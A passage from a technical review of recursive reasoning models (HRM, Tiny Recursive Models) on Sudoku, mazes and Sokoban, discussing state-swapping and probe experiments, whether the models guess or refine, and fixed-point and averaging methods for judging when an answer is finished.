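In Sudoku, the solution seems to be in the high-level state. Erasing that state at every step reduced the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points. Freezing it near the start caused a 9.1-point drop, and freezing it later caused a smaller one. Copying a later high-level state into an earlier step of the same puzzle raised accuracy slightly.

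In mazes, by contrast, the answer was largely settled after a single update, but the model continued to depend on its stored state. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the low-level state with one from another maze, from the fourth step onwards, they destroyed 43 to 56% of the valid paths. The model still received the correct maze as input, so it was evidently not recomputing its path from scratch at each step. Swapping the high-level state made little difference until the final step.

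Their probes gave a warning about decodable information. From the high-level state, a linear probe could tell with 95.7% accuracy whether the model's path through a maze was valid. To test whether the model uses such a direction w, scaled to length 1, they removed it from the hidden state z:

z′ = z − (z · w) w

This changed the model's answers no more than removing a random direction did. In sparse autoencoders trained on the hidden states, removing the 50 most active features reduced Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random features reduced it by 3.40.

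In Sokoban, by contrast, adding a probe's direction often redirected the agent. The kind of edit may explain part of the difference. Adding a direction supplies a new instruction, whereas removing one from a state with 512 numbers per square may leave the same information available elsewhere. What the probe reads also matters. The Sokoban probes read the moves themselves, but whether a path is valid is a judgement about the answer, and a model could produce the path without using that judgement.

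Most of Rodrigues and Kang's evidence for refinement is compatible with guessing, because it averages over many puzzles. If HRM solves each Sudoku by a sudden jump, later states will still be better on average, since HRM will have made the jump on more puzzles by then. Freezing the state later will also do less damage.

The sudden jumps don't prove that HRM guesses. With an input of 0.55, for example, the one-unit memory takes 26 steps to flip its bit. Someone who sees only the sign of h would see no change for 25 steps and then a sudden switch, although every step moved h closer to switching.

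In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined the hidden state as well as the answer. They ran Tiny Recursive Models, which normally stop after 16 steps, for 512 steps on 1,000 hard Sudokus. One version's success rate rose from 59.2% to 87.5%, so about two thirds of its apparent failures were unfinished computations. On puzzles it solved late, the state moved by about the same amount at each step until the solution appeared. At that step, the high-level state made its largest change so far in 99.3% of cases, and afterwards the movement fell sharply. On puzzles it never solved, the state was still moving at step 512.

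This pattern looks more like a series of attempts than a gradual approach, but steady movement could also be steady progress. It also seems to conflict with *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* (2026), where failed runs of the Tiny Recursive Model levelled off at stable attractors with a high error. The two findings are compatible if the state circles within a region where every answer is wrong, because the error can then stay constant while the state moves. That paper favours a third description, in which the model searches a landscape of attractors. This is search only in a weak sense, since the description doesn't require the model to compare candidate answers.

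Evidence about where information travels also fits more than one account. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) added noise to the hidden state at one square and measured how much of the resulting change stayed nearby. In the Tiny Recursive Model's high-level state, 58% of the immediate change stayed within one square along the maze path, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. Across cycles, only 3.9% of the effect was local. The model seems to write information locally and spread it over repeated cycles, somewhat as the Sokoban network extends a route from square to square. But a wrong answer could spread in the same way as a right one. They also found that the hidden state changes most at the first step in mazes and over several steps in Sudoku, so the dispute about guessing mainly concerns Sudoku.

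One experiment that could decide between guessing and refinement would measure whether time already spent brings the solution closer:

1. Choose a puzzle that the model solves late, and save its hidden state at several moments before the solution appears.
2. Make many slightly disturbed copies of each saved state, and let them all run on.
3. Record how many more steps each copy needs.

If the model refines its answer, runs started from copies of its later states should need fewer additional steps to finish, but if it guesses, the number should stay about the same. A guesser with a 5% chance of success at each step needs 20 more steps on average, whether it has already run for 5 steps or for 60. The states compared must come from the same puzzle, because the puzzles still unsolved after 60 steps are mostly the ones that are hard for the model.

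### Training a network to rest only on solutions

Several groups have tried to make reaching a fixed point a reliable sign that the solution is correct. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) trained a relative of the Tiny Recursive Model from random starting states and added a little noise to each update. This is meant to make the model converge to a correct fixed point from more states. With 64 steps and a single start, the model solved 93.0% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, and with 128 starts per puzzle it solved 99.8%.

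They could then pick the start whose state had come closest to converging. This worked better than a majority vote for their model but could work worse for an ordinary Tiny Recursive Model, which sometimes converged to wrong answers. They therefore describe convergence as a learned proxy for correctness, whose reliability depends on training. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) likewise uses convergence to a fixed point as the signal to stop computing. The models in *Solve the Loop* (2026) settle quickly on a single attractor, but the one trained on Sudoku-Extreme solves only 91.4% of the puzzles. If it also settles on the puzzles it fails to solve, 8.6% of the states it settles on are wrong.

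A different approach accepts that the state may keep moving. Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, average the scores that the output layer g gives over all the states s(1) to s(T) that the network has visited:

average score = (1/T) · sum over t of g(s(t))

An invariant measure is a distribution over states that the update leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, all the probability is on one state. If the state alternates between two points, each point has half the probability. The average score can therefore converge even if the state keeps changing.

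To test this, they trained models to predict either from the final state, as Huang, Geng and Kolter do, or from the average. They counted a run as settled if its high-level state changed by less than 5% at each of the last 64 updates, and checked whether the answer stayed correct throughout those updates. The figures are averages over three training runs of the same model design.

| Puzzle and method | Runs that kept moving | Settled runs that stayed correct | Moving runs that stayed correct |
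|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, final state | 4.5% | 100.0% | 11.6% |
| Sudoku, average | 50.3% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Maze, final state | 18.6% | 99.9% | 11.7% |
| Maze, average | 50.8% | 100.0% | 97.5% |

For the models that predict from the final state, coming to rest strongly indicates a correct answer, and continued movement usually indicates a wrong one. The models trained on averages were nearly always right whether or not they came to rest. Whether continued movement suggests an error therefore depends on how the network was trained to use its states. The share of runs that kept moving varied widely between training runs, so the 50% figures are rough.

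Averaging itself accounts for some of the stability, because after 1,000 updates each new state changes the average by only about a thousandth. It can't explain why the answers are correct. When Inui and colleagues retrained only the output layer of a trained Sudoku model to use averages, about 80% of the runs whose state kept changing gave a stable wrong answer.

### Removing a false resting state

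Running a network for longer can't correct a wrong answer that it has fully settled on. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, gave Tiny Recursive Models up to 6,400 steps and accepted the first answer that obeyed the rules. Sudoku accuracy rose from 86.0% to 98.2%, but accuracy on a set of hard mazes stayed at 91.6%. Randomly disturbing the hidden state raised maze accuracy only to 92.4%.

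Shi and colleagues changed the puzzle instead. They wrote a tentative digit or path square into the input, or restated the puzzle in an equivalent form, and restarted the model. It then solved 99.94% of Sudokus and practically all the mazes when a program checked the answers, and 99.70% of Sudokus and 99.1% of mazes without the program.

This works for the same reason that an input can flip a one-unit memory. Shi and colleagues proved, with computer assistance, that changing the input can remove a false attracting fixed point in small models trained on 4 by 4 Sudokus. Ren and Liu's relabelling may help in a similar way.

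### What carries over to agents that act

These results would affect what counts as a finished plan in a fixed-point study of the Sokoban network. Researchers should check both that the path channels have stopped changing and that the route would solve the level, for example by running it in a simulator. If the network has settled on a route that fails, more thinking steps won't help, which could explain some of the levels it still fails after thinking.

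Unlike a puzzle solver, an agent may escape an incorrect fixed point by acting, because each move changes the board and therefore the network's update. Walking in a loop before the first push would change the input without any risk, while relying on a push to change it would be riskier. But extra computation while standing still could replace most of the Sokoban network's loops, so changing the input is apparently not necessary very often.

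The high accuracy of settled answers in puzzle solvers doesn't carry over to agents. Training compares a puzzle solver's output with the whole solution, so a settled state that gives a correct output must contain enough information to produce every square. An agent outputs a single move, so its hidden state could settle with the right next move and no information about later moves, and training on reward alone might never correct this.

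A correct fixed point in a puzzle solver isn't necessarily a plan. A completed Sudoku, for example, doesn't specify an order of moves. A maze solution does describe a route, but DT-Net seems to find it by eliminating dead ends rather than by comparing routes, and the network never has to follow that route.
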